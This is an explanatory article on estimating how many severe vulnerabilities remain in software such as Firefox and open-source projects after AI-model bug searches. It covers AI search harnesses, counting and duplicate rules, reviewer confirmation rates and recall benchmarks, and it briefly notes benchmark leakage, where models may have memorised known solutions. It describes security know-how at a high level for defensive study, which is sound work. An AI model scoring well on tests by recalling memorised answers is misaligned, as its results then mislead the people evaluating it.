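# Estimating how many severe software vulnerabilities remain after a large AI search, and whether later models will find fewer

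## What AI bug searches have found and what they leave unknown

A software vulnerability is a defect that an attacker could use to break a security guarantee, such as that a web page cannot read the files on a visitor's computer. Large programs tend to have many vulnerabilities, and some go unnoticed in released code for years. In 2026 AI models began to find hundreds of them in a single web browser and thousands across the open-source software that other programs rely on. Maintainers know how many vulnerabilities each search found, but they would much rather know how many are left, and whether the next, better model will find fewer because most of the old ones are gone.

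### Vulnerabilities, ratings and counts

A vulnerability is *latent* while it is present in released code and unknown to the maintainers. *Zero-day* means much the same thing. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses it for security flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. A vulnerability that becomes public usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies its entry in a shared catalogue. CVE numbers are a poor count of bugs because one entry can cover many. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, groups the bugs that its own staff find into "rollup" entries. One of these for the Firefox 150 release covers 154 bugs, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

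Projects also rate vulnerabilities by severity, often on their own scales. On Mozilla's scale, a bug is sec-high if normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. Sec-critical is technically the same severity, but Mozilla reserves that label for bugs that are already public or that attackers are known to use. A sec-moderate bug would be sec-high if it didn't require the victim to take unusual and complex steps. A sec-low bug is an annoyance, such as a harmless crash.

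A *severe* vulnerability is one that the project rates high or critical on its own scale. Mozilla assigns its sec-high rating based on predictable symptoms, such as the program using memory it has already released, and generally doesn't build an attack to check whether the bug is usable. Because Firefox has several layers of defence, an attacker usually needs to chain more than one severe bug together to carry out a successful attack.

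Finally, a *false positive* is a reported vulnerability that turns out not to be one. Anyone can prompt a language model for a plausible report with almost no effort, but an engineer then has to spend hours refuting it. Until early 2026, most open-source maintainers associated AI bug reports with false positives.

### Fuzzing

Before AI models could do this work, the main automated method was fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A typical fuzzer takes sample files, mutates them at random, and measures which parts of the code each mutated file reaches, so that it can favour inputs that reach new code. According to Mozilla's *Fuzzing*, a manual for Firefox developers, people must supply a fuzzer with a *fuzzing target* and an *oracle*. The target is a small test program that feeds the generated data into one part of the software. The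 oracle is a signal that a fault has occurred, such as a crash or a report from AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects illegal uses of memory, including ones that would not have crashed the program.

(The fuzzing literature often calls the target a "harness". In AI searches a harness is something else, namely the software around a model that gives it code, tools and a way to test its suspicions.)

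Fuzzing finds many vulnerabilities, but only where someone has written a target, which is slow manual work. Google's OSS-Fuzz, which has fuzzed open-source projects for free since 2016, had helped fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects by August 2023, according to *Not In My Git Yard* (2026). GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives examples of vulnerabilities missed because of poor coverage. GStreamer, a media framework, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. Its two active fuzzers together ran about 19% of its code. OpenSSL, a heavily studied cryptography library, had 139 fuzzers. In another case, the critical bug was in a library that shipped by default with a popular document viewer but that nobody had added to the fuzzing build.

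Even a fuzzer that covers all the code can miss bugs, because it can run a line thousands of times without hitting the one value that breaks it. Other bugs appear only with inputs of more than two gigabytes or after seconds of running time, and fuzzers usually stop well short of both. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay on where AI bug-finding leads, Chauvin adds that fuzzers basically can't reach network protocols or many whole classes of vulnerability.

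An AI model found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the bug, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a large bug-hunting programme. The code breaks only when a single video frame contains 65,536 slices, and frames in real video have a handful.

A clean fuzzing record is good evidence only about faults that the oracle can detect in code that the fuzz targets reach. The bugs that survive fuzzing tend to be the kinds that fuzzers can't trigger, and some of those may be easy to find by reading the source code.

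### How an AI search works

That is what the AI searches of 2026 do. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the harness that the AI company Anthropic used, and it is surprisingly simple:

1. The researchers set up an isolated container, cut off from the internet, with the program and its source code inside.
2. The model ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold interesting bugs. A file of constants gets a 1. A file that parses raw data from the internet gets a 5.
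3. Starting from the top of that ranking, separate copies of the model each take a different file, with a short prompt that amounts to a request to find a vulnerability.
4. Each copy reads the code and forms a suspicion. It then builds a test case and runs the program to see whether the suspicion holds, repeating as needed.
5. The copy returns either a statement that it found no bug or a report with steps to reproduce one.
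6. A last copy of the model reviews each report and filters out bugs that are real but trivial.

Step 4, in which the model runs its own test case, made AI bug searches practical. Mozilla had asked older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to look for vulnerabilities only by reading code, but got too many false positives to use the method. A model that can run its own test case can discard any suspected bug that doesn't reproduce. For memory errors, AddressSanitizer detects whether the error occurs, much as in fuzzing. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs Anthropic sent to Mozilla in one campaign were real.

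"Real" here means only that the bug existed, and most of the 112 turned out to have no bearing on security. Checking for memory corruption and crashes is also much less help with flaws in a program's logic, which may cause neither. The reports that reach maintainers have already been filtered, and Schneier points out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public doesn't know how often the model wrongly flagged sound code before that.

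Luck plays a large part in any single run. Anthropic ran its harness about a thousand times over OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for a total of under $20,000. The worst bug it found there was 27 years old. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have identified that run in advance. It therefore helps to treat the whole campaign as one *search*, meaning a given model with a given harness and budget, run on a given codebase. A vulnerability's *detectability* is the chance that one such search finds it. Detectability varies enormously: a missing length check in an obvious place may turn up in nearly every search, while a fault that depends on three distant parts of the program may turn up in one search out of fifty.

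### The Firefox campaign

Firefox is the best-documented case. New bugs in it are hard to find because Mozilla and outside researchers have fuzzed and reviewed its code for more than two decades.

Ben Asher and colleagues at Anthropic first tested whether Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model, could reproduce vulnerabilities that people had already found in earlier versions of Firefox. It reproduced a high percentage, but they weren't sure how to interpret the result, because its training data might have included descriptions of those bugs. So they had it search the current version, where any bug it found would have to be new.

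They started with the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. The model reported its first memory vulnerability after twenty minutes. By the time the researchers had validated and filed it, the model had produced fifty more unique inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla asked them to send everything in bulk. Over two weeks the search covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and produced the 112 reports. Twenty-two were vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many as it fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. Most of the fixes shipped in Firefox 148, which SC Media (2026) dates to 24 February.

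Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, published in March, noted that some of the lower-severity bugs were the kind fuzzing also catches, while others were logic errors that fuzzers had never uncovered. Mozilla compared the situation to the early days of fuzzing and expected a "substantial backlog" of newly discoverable bugs across widely used software.

Mozilla's engineers then started their own search. They built a harness on top of their fuzzing infrastructure and used Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes, bugs that let an attacker out of the restricted process in which Firefox runs each website. Once that worked, they ran many copies in parallel, each assigned to one file, and connected the output to their normal process for removing duplicates, rating bugs and shipping fixes. When Anthropic gave them early access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, they only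 had to switch models.

Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, released in April 2026. Mozilla rated 180 of them sec-high, 80 sec-moderate and 11 sec-low. One was a 15-year-old bug in the code for a minor form element, which the model triggered by combining edge cases in distant parts of the browser. Another was a 20-year-old bug in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents. Fuzzers had missed a third bug for years, though triggering it took only a tiny test page containing a table with more than 65,535 rows. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes from all sources that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

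Some of the increase from 22 bugs to 271 surely came from the second model being better, but the harness, the people running it, the amount of computing and the parts of the browser under search had also changed. The share of bugs rated severe on Mozilla's scale hardly moved, from 64% in the first search to 66% in the second. If the first search, in February, had found most of the severe bugs and left the minor ones, that share should have dropped.

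The logs also recorded the model's many attempts to escape the sandbox by a route that human researchers had used in earlier years. All of them failed because Mozilla had since redesigned the browser to close that route. Unlike a list of bugs found, a thorough but unsuccessful search of one area gives some reason to think that no bugs remain there, at least none that an equally capable searcher could find.

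### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic extended the search beyond Firefox by launching Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain critical software. The aim was to let them find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers had comparable models, and Anthropic held the model back from general release for the same reason. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

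Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that by 22 May the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities rated high or critical. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its findings there high or critical, but human reviewers confirmed only some of those they checked.

### Nearly exhausted, or vast?

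Suppose a search finds 180 severe vulnerabilities in a browser. Those could be most of the ones there, or only a small fraction.

The trouble is that the number found depends on two unknowns. Call the *findable total* *N*: the number of severe vulnerabilities that a stated class of searchers could find, given enough effort. Let *p* be the average detectability of those vulnerabilities. Then the expected haul from one search is

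*expected finds = N × p*

The search finds 180 vulnerabilities on average both when *N* = 225 and *p* = 0.8 and when *N* = 1,800 and *p* = 0.1, but it leaves 45 in the first case and 1,620 in the second. Maintainers would see the same number of findings in both cases, yet they should plan very differently. They need to know the *share found*, which is the number of severe vulnerabilities found so far divided by the findable total, and a search gives only the numerator.

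Firefox's history is consistent with either many or few severe bugs remaining. The 14 found in February turned out to be a small part of the total, because 180 were found in April. Those 180 may also be a small part, or they may be most of the total, with the February search too weak to show how many there were. Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that they had not yet found all the latent bugs and were still scanning selected areas of the code, so some of the remaining bugs may be in files that no model had yet examined.

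In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla called the defects "finite" and said that defenders could now finally find them all. Chauvin's best guess was that 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the codebases Mythos Preview had reviewed had been found, counting those found by fuzzing and earlier models.

Researchers have several ways to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain after a search. They can give a model code with known or planted vulnerabilities and count how many it finds. They can also compare two independent searches, since a large overlap suggests that little remains, or look at how often a single search finds the same bugs again. The pace of discovery and the age of the bugs found also give some information, and searching the same code with a later model tests any earlier estimate. All of these methods start from a count, so researchers first have to decide which bugs to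 include.

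## Deciding which vulnerabilities to count

An estimate of the share of vulnerabilities found depends on four choices made before any calculation: which code to cover, whose severity scale to use, which searchers and what budget define a "findable" vulnerability, and when two reports count as the same bug. Different choices can change the estimate severalfold, even if the software doesn't change.

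### The code and the starting date

The simplest choice is a single released version, such as Firefox 149. Its code never changes, so every search of it draws on the same set of bugs. Maintainers usually care more about the code they are working on, which gains and loses bugs every week. Suppose one team searches a browser's current code in February and another searches it in April. The April team may find bugs that developers added in March. Anyone who counts those as bugs the February team missed will think the February search was weaker than it was.

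Counting vulnerabilities also requires deciding which code to include. Anthropic's public dashboard of findings in open-source software lists a high-severity bug in NSS, a cryptography library that Firefox uses (Anthropic, 2026). That bug belongs in a count for Firefox only if the count covers libraries. If a search covered only some of the files, its results don't show how many vulnerabilities are in the others.

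The starting date can matter even more, because the share found includes bugs that developers have already fixed. If AI models have just found 180 severe vulnerabilities in a program and 400 findable ones remain, the share found is 180 out of 580, or 31%. Counting another 600 that fuzzers and people found over the previous ten years raises the share to 780 out of 1,180, or 66%, but the same 400 remain. Anyone who reports a share should therefore also report the number remaining. Chauvin's guess of 70–80% includes vulnerabilities found by fuzzers and earlier models, so it isn't an estimate of the share Mythos Preview found on its own.

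### The severity scale

Mozilla gives two reasons for rating memory bugs by their crash symptoms without building exploits. Assuming that any such bug is exploitable with enough effort makes engineers less likely to dismiss a dangerous one, and not building exploits leaves more time to find and fix bugs.

This rule is useful for estimation because it is nearly mechanical: the same bug should get the same rating whether a fuzzer, a person or a model finds it. But a count of sec-high bugs, such as Firefox's 180, probably includes some that no attacker could ever use.

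It's also best to count sec-high and sec-critical together, because they differ only in whether a bug is already public or under attack. A count of sec-critical bugs alone would mostly measure how much attention Firefox's bugs had attracted.

### Existing, reachable and findable vulnerabilities

The number of vulnerabilities in a system depends on its owner's security policy as well as its code. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) gives the example of a DNS server, which looks up the addresses of websites. Answering queries from anyone on the internet is acceptable if the owner runs the server as a public service, but it is a vulnerability if the server is meant only for a local network.

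A narrower total counts only the vulnerabilities that an attacker can reach. A faulty function is harmless if no outside input gets to it, and some faults are reachable only by an attacker who has already broken through another defence. Many of the vulnerabilities Mozilla has found with AI are of the second kind. When the model looks for sandbox escapes, Mozilla lets it alter Firefox's source code, provided the altered code runs only inside the sandboxed process. This simulates an attacker who has already taken over that process through another bug.

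Researchers can't estimate either of these totals from search data. They can estimate only the findable total, meaning what a stated class of searchers could find with enough effort. To see why, write *pᵢ* for the detectability of vulnerability *i*. The expected haul from one search is the sum of these chances:

*expected finds = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …*

A vulnerability with *pᵢ* = 0 adds nothing to this sum and never appears in a repeat search or in the overlap between two searches. If two programs were identical except that one had a thousand extra vulnerabilities that no current model can recognise, every search by a current model would give the same results on both, so any formula based on those results would give the same estimate for both. Reachability raises a similar problem. Engineers can check a sample of the bugs found to estimate how many findable ones are reachable, but they learn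 nothing about reachable bugs that the searchers can't find.

"Enough effort" needs a limit too. If searches are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* searches finds a bug with detectability *p* is

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

With no limit on effort, even a very weak model might eventually find almost any bug, so the count needs a search budget. A workable rule is to call a bug findable if the stated searchers have at least an even chance of finding it within that budget. For example, a bug that turns up in one search out of a thousand counts as findable if the budget is at least about 693 searches. A budget of 100 searches includes bugs with a detectability of about 0.7% or more, and a budget of 1,000 includes bugs down to about 0.07%.

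A stronger model can therefore find more bugs in total, even in unchanged code. Suppose a search has found 180 severe bugs, which is 80% of the 225 that one model could find. If its successor could find 600, including all of those 225, the share found drops to 30% when the successor is released. Both percentages are correct, because each is measured against what a different class of searchers could find.

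The class also has to include every searcher whose discoveries are counted. If the 180 include bugs that only a fuzzer could find, the total has to include everything that fuzzers and models could find together. Otherwise the share found could exceed 100%.

### When two reports describe the same bug

Engineers often call two crashes the same vulnerability if one fix would remove both. Spring points out that this rule doesn't settle the count, because someone still has to decide whether edits to several lines are one fix or two. If a programmer copied a faulty length check into ten functions, a search might return ten reports, and correcting that one mistake would take ten edits. Counting ten vulnerabilities is as defensible as counting one, but a researcher has to apply the same rule to every search.

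Even a careful team can miss duplicates on a large scale. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of its totals fell in November because many findings Anthropic had already reported to maintainers duplicated its other findings. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, the ledger had two entries marked as duplicates in September and more than 1,650 in November, over a fifth of its 7,349 entries.

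Anthropic applies the duplicate label only to repeats among its own findings, so VulnCheck seems to have misread the increase in duplicates as a sign that other people had found and fixed the bugs while Anthropic's reports waited. The duplicates still complicate estimation. Another 30,000 or so candidates haven't reached the ledger, and many of them may also be duplicates, since they have presumably had less scrutiny.

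Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve, so a bug found by one model is increasingly likely to turn up in another model's search. Adding the totals from several searches will therefore overstate the number of distinct bugs by a growing margin. When researchers compare two searches to estimate how many bugs remain, missing a duplicate makes the overlap look too small and the estimate too high.

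Counting CVE numbers doesn't solve the problem, because the count can be too high or too low. One of Anthropic's findings in the FreeBSD operating system has two CVE numbers, and its title names two separate faults. In Firefox, a single CVE number can cover more than a hundred bugs.

### Four totals for one month of Firefox fixes

Published figures for Firefox in April 2026 range from 3 to 423. All of them are correct, but they count different things, as Mozilla explained when readers noticed the mismatch:

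| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 3 | CVE entries that credit Anthropic directly, for bugs that its researchers had sent to Mozilla a couple of months earlier |
| 271 | Bugs that Mythos Preview found in Mozilla's own search and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 |
| 316 | Bugs in the three grouped advisories for Firefox 150 (154 + 55 + 107) |
| 423 | Security bugs that Mozilla fixed in all its April releases |

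The grouped advisories contain 45 more bugs than the 271 because they cover bugs that Mozilla's staff found by any method, including fuzzing, manual inspection and the same AI harness with other models.

Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in April: 271 credited to Mythos Preview, 41 reported by outsiders, and 111 found by Mozilla's staff. The staff found roughly a third of the 111 with Mythos Preview, but Mozilla fixed these in releases that the 271 doesn't cover. They found another third with other models and the rest with techniques such as fuzzing. So Mythos Preview found about 308 of the bugs fixed in April.

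Mozilla broke down only 271 of the fixes by severity, and 180 of those were sec-high. Any number of the other 152 could also have been severe. From these figures alone, the number of severe bugs Mozilla fixed in April, which is the numerator of the share found, could be anywhere from 180 to 332.

*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) announced that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug its staff find, instead of grouping them under one CVE number. Mozilla made the change because it expects the rules for assigning CVE numbers to change. Under the old practice, 316 bugs produced 3 CVE entries, rather than one each.

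A chart of Firefox CVEs over time would therefore show a steep rise at the switch even if the number of bugs stayed level. Researchers can correct for this by counting the individual bugs listed under each old entry. Counts per release are also hard to compare over time, because Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September 2026 and each release now has less time to accumulate fixes. Comparing Firefox with other browsers is harder still because, as Braun and Kerschbaumer note, companies don't have to assign CVE numbers to bugs they discover themselves. A browser may therefore have few CVEs just because its company doesn't publish the bugs it finds.

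### From candidates to confirmed bugs in open-source software

Firefox at least has one organisation that rates every bug. Anthropic's open-source scan has no such referee, so its totals depend heavily on who did the rating. The 6,202 findings that Mythos Preview itself rated high or critical came from 23,019 issues that it had reported by 22 May 2026. Reviewers, nearly all of them at six outside security firms, had carefully assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. Anthropic reports that 1,587 of those (90.6%) were real and that the reviewers confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Applying that rate to the whole group gives

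*6,202 × 1,094 ÷ 1,752 ≈ 3,870 severe vulnerabilities*

The true figure would very likely be within about 120 of this estimate if reviewers had drawn the 1,752 at random, but there is no sign that they did. Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity findings, and within this group reviewers may well have started with those that looked worst or had the clearest evidence. The other 4,450 would then have a lower confirmation rate. At 50%, the total would be about 3,320. Findings in the same project also tend to be confirmed or rejected together because they depend on the same view of what counts as an attack, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests.

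The calculation also errs in the other direction, because it leaves out the 16,817 issues that the model rated medium or low. If 3% of those were really severe, they would add about 500.

The severity ratings are a bigger problem. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at findings that both Claude and the project's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. The maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's severe ratings, whereas the security firms agreed with 69% of its severe ratings for bugs they confirmed as real. Using the maintainers' rate instead lowers the estimate from 3,870 to 3,150 or less. Maintainers usually rate a bug only when they publish an advisory, so this comparison has its own selection problem. Still, the choice of rater changes the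 estimate by several hundred, far more than the sampling error.

By 2 November the number of candidates had grown to 37,966. Reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Applying that rate to all the candidates gives a much worse estimate than the one from May, at nearly 36,000 real vulnerabilities. Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability as a candidate before anyone has checked it, whatever its severity, while reviewers concentrate on the severe ones. Anthropic also counts a finding as a true positive if someone else had already reported the bug, or if the maintainers won't fix it because, for example, the faulty code isn't normally reachable.

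A more reliable count is the 629 bugs that maintainers had patched, since they thought each one was worth fixing. This count is too low, because patches take time and Anthropic had reported only 5,087 findings by then. Of those, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check.

Confirmation rates can also differ sharply between projects, so the average rate for a thousand projects is not a reliable estimate for a single one. For example, Anthropic began sending findings from an automatic scanning service to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers had judged that 19 of the 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

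Much larger totals exist for the companies in Project Glasswing. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes Anthropic as counting at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from its partners between April and July, plus 5,500 from open-source scanning by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey. These figures pool many companies' code and presumably many severity scales, so they can't be the numerator for any particular codebase. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, since bugs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix in their own software never appear in the ledger.

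### Whether anyone can know the remainder

Spring argues that all such counting is misguided, because a useful piece of software always contains more undiscovered vulnerabilities. The argument relies on the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem. Spring argues by contradiction:

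1. Suppose there were a general method that could take any program, any input and any numbered state of the program, and report whether that state is secure.
2. The method would have to know which states the program has, and therefore whether there is a last one.
3. A program with a last state stops, and a program without one runs forever. The method would therefore solve the halting problem.
4. Nothing can solve the halting problem, so there is no such method.

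Spring argues that a machine with unlimited memory is still the better model for a program with a network connection, even though real computers have limited memory, because the program can receive input forever. Even a program with no outside input and 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10 to the power of 8.4 billion possible states, and cryptographers already consider 10 to the power of 77 too many to search. Spring concludes that questions about measures such as defect density, the number of faults per unit of code, are not well formed, and that defenders should concentrate on patching quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks.

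The proof doesn't fully support the conclusion. The halting problem rules out a single method that works for every program, but Spring accepts that analysts regularly prove specific properties of specific systems. The number of states is also a poor guide to the number of vulnerabilities. One missing length check can make an enormous number of states unsafe, and one fix removes them all. Spring even counts equivalent crashing states as one vulnerability by convention. If a vulnerability is something that a distinct fix removes, a program with a finite number of lines has a finite number of vulnerabilities.

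More importantly, estimating a total doesn't require a list of everything in it. Every run of an AI search has a limit on time or cost, so it always stops. It either returns a reproducible bug or it doesn't, and researchers can repeat it and count the results. The findable total is what such runs would return within a budget. Spring also objects that statistical estimates need independent searches and a clear rule for duplicates. Those are serious practical difficulties, but they don't follow from the halting problem.

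Spring is right about the total number of vulnerabilities that exist. Even if searchers had found everything in the findable total, an unknown number could remain outside it. But Spring leaves open a more practical question: whether defenders can make the next vulnerability cost an attacker more to find than it is worth. A findable total with a stated budget helps to answer that. If few findable vulnerabilities remain, an attacker with similar tools would probably have to spend more than the budget to find another.

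### Stating the quantity

A complete statement of the share found fills in every blank here:

> By [date], searchers had found [share] of the vulnerabilities in scope, leaving [number]. A vulnerability is in scope if [who] would rate it [levels], it was present in [version, files and libraries], and [models, harnesses and other tools] would have at least [chance] of finding it with [budget]. Vulnerabilities that meet [rule for duplicates] count as one.

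For Firefox, with an invented budget and result, it might read:

> This count covers vulnerabilities in the scanned files of Firefox 149, excluding libraries, that Mozilla would rate sec-high or sec-critical. It includes only those that Mythos Preview, running in Mozilla's harness, would have at least an even chance of finding with 100 runs per file, and it treats all crashes that one patch fixes as one vulnerability. Searchers had found 80% of these vulnerabilities by the release of Firefox 150, leaving 45.

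## Measuring the share of known or planted bugs that a search finds

The most direct way to learn how much a search misses is to run it on code that contains bugs the researchers already know about. Suppose a team plants 30 severe bugs in a program and runs its usual search without telling the model where they are. If the search finds 24 of them, its *recall* is 24 out of 30, or 80%. Suppose it also finds 60 real vulnerabilities that nobody knew about. If it finds real bugs as readily as planted ones, those 60 are about 80% of the real total:

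*estimated total = new finds ÷ recall = 60 ÷ 0.80 = 75*

About 15 would then remain. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this method, called error seeding, in the early 1970s to judge how thoroughly testers had checked a program.

Thirty planted bugs is a small sample, and a search whose true recall was 65% or 90% could plausibly have found 24 of them. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 62.7% to 90.5%, which puts the total number of real bugs between 66 and 96. The number remaining, which is what maintainers care about, could be anywhere from 6 to 36. The true range is a little wider, because luck also affects how many of the real bugs the search finds. With 120 planted bugs and the same measured recall, the number remaining would be between about 10 and 23.

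The counts of planted and real bugs found must also reflect the same checks. Suppose the model's raw reports match 24 of 30 planted bugs, but reviewers would have rejected four of those reports as unconvincing. If the 60 real finds were counted after review, the right recall is 20 out of 30, and the estimated total rises from 75 to 90.

The hardest part of this method is justifying the assumption that the search finds unknown bugs as readily as known or planted ones. How badly that assumption fails depends on where the known or planted bugs come from.

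### Planted bugs

The largest seeding exercise so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. The organisers wrote most of the bugs by hand so that no language model could have seen them in training, and modelled them on past vulnerabilities.

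In the semifinal, nearly 40 systems searched altered versions of five programs, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite. Together they found 22 planted vulnerabilities, according to DARPA (2024). AIxCC's results slides give the number planted as 59, so recall was 37%. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists found 54 out of 63 a year later, or 86%. DARPA first announced 70 planted bugs for the final, which would have made recall 77%, and then corrected the number.

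The 86% is the combined recall of seven systems, since a bug counted as found if any of them found it. Each system had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of model credits. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK* and found that 30 of the 63 bugs were in tasks that supplied the code change containing the bug, so a system had at most about 1,400 changed lines to examine. The systems were also given fuzzing targets for every scored project.

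Many of the planted bugs were also easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs three times, for up to six hours each time, and it found 34 of the 63 bugs, including 30 of the 40 in C and 4 of the 23 in Java. The organisers had made many of the C bugs easy for fuzzers to find because they wanted to test how well the systems could write fixes. A few bugs were artificial backdoors labelled with a "flag" string, as in a hacking puzzle. The finalists found 22 of the 29 bugs that the fuzzer missed (76%), and 15 of those 22 were in tasks that supplied the code change.

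Some planted bugs were probably harder to find than natural ones. Every system missed two bugs in curl that sat behind layers of encryption and encoding. Other misses had nothing to do with the bugs' difficulty. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through, and some systems ran out of disk space or memory while building Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. In a PDF library, one easily triggered hang kept interrupting the search for deeper bugs. These failures should count against recall, since a real search can fail in the same ways. But this also means that fixing one configuration error can change a system's recall a lot.

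The finalists' systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities, so it's possible to try the formula on them:

*18 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 21*

That would leave three vulnerabilities in the 24 projects used in the final, which is hard to believe. Anthropic's 2026 scan found almost four severe vulnerabilities per open-source project by the earlier estimate of 3,870, which would be about 90 in 24 projects. The comparison is crude, because the projects differ in size and the 2026 model was much stronger than anything the finalists had. Still, three is far too low if the finalists' projects were at all typical.

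The competition tested systems built on 2025 models. Nobody has published a comparable test with planted bugs for the models that searched Firefox. Maintainers could run one on their own code, but the planted bugs would have to resemble the ones they have failed to find, and they don't know what those look like.

### Old bugs restored from history

Researchers can avoid the problem of artificial bugs by testing the search on real bugs that have since been fixed. They check out a version of the program from before the fix, run the search on it, and see whether the search finds the bug.

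*eyeballvul*, an open-source benchmark, automates this. It takes published vulnerabilities in open-source projects and, for each project, picks the smallest set of old versions that together contain all of them. By 2024 it covered 24,385 vulnerabilities in 5,922 repositories. A language model then matches the tested model's reports against the published list. In the worked example on the project's page, Claude 3 Opus found three of the six known vulnerabilities in a small web application. Six bugs are far too few for an estimate, and the benchmark's developer chose the application partly because its bugs were easy. One pass over the full benchmark would cost more than $300,000 at $15 per million tokens, so most testers would have to use a sample.

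The most useful part of *eyeballvul*'s design is that it scores vulnerabilities published before the end of a model's training data separately from later ones, because the model may have memorized the earlier ones. Its developer meant to update it weekly so that there would always be some later ones. Leakage is a problem in this field. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of a set of hacking puzzles that put one frontier model's rate of leaked solutions at about 14%.

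In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found no benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities in source code that still left the best models much room to improve. CyberGym, the best-known candidate, doesn't measure discovery because it gives the model a description of the bug and requires it to trigger a crash.

The best scores on newer tests are well below the maximum. depthfirst, a security company, built a private benchmark from old versions of real software (*Introducing dfbench v1*, 2026). Semgrep, another company, tested models on access-control bugs, which let one user reach another user's data (*We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, 2026). ZeroPath used individual functions with known vulnerabilities (*Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*). Ji, Liu and colleagues gave models whole repositories together with the published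 advisory for each bug (*VulnGym*, 2026).

| Test | Known bugs | What the model receives | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath | 435 vulnerable C functions | The functions themselves | 25–29% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| depthfirst | 910, in 253 old snapshots | One or more whole repositories, no network | Roughly 20–70%, depending on the model |
| Semgrep | 144 access-control bugs in four codebases | Whole codebases | 7–38% for models with little or no added harness, 72% with a specialised one |
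| Ji and colleagues | The 31 hardest of 184 advisories | A repository and a description of the bug | 23% at best |

Most of this spread comes from how the testers set up and scored the search. Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses, one of which Semgrep sells, and the model's recall varied by a factor of 6.5. Mythos found 20 of the 144 bugs, or 13.9%, which put it 15th out of 17. But it ran in a general-purpose harness that looks for many kinds of vulnerability, and Semgrep matched its reports to the known bugs by a different rule from the one it used for the other models.

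Ji and colleagues show how a strict matching rule can lower recall. A model gets credit only if it identifies both where an attacker's input enters and where the damage happens, each to within five lines. A description that explained the bug correctly but used a different starting point would get no credit.

Recall is also hard to interpret unless the tester reports false positives with it. depthfirst observed that the more powerful models found more of the known bugs partly because they reported more of everything, including many problems that a human expert wouldn't file. In the Firefox search, Mozilla reached its count of 180 after discarding anything that didn't reproduce. Dividing that count by the recall of an unfiltered search would underestimate the total.

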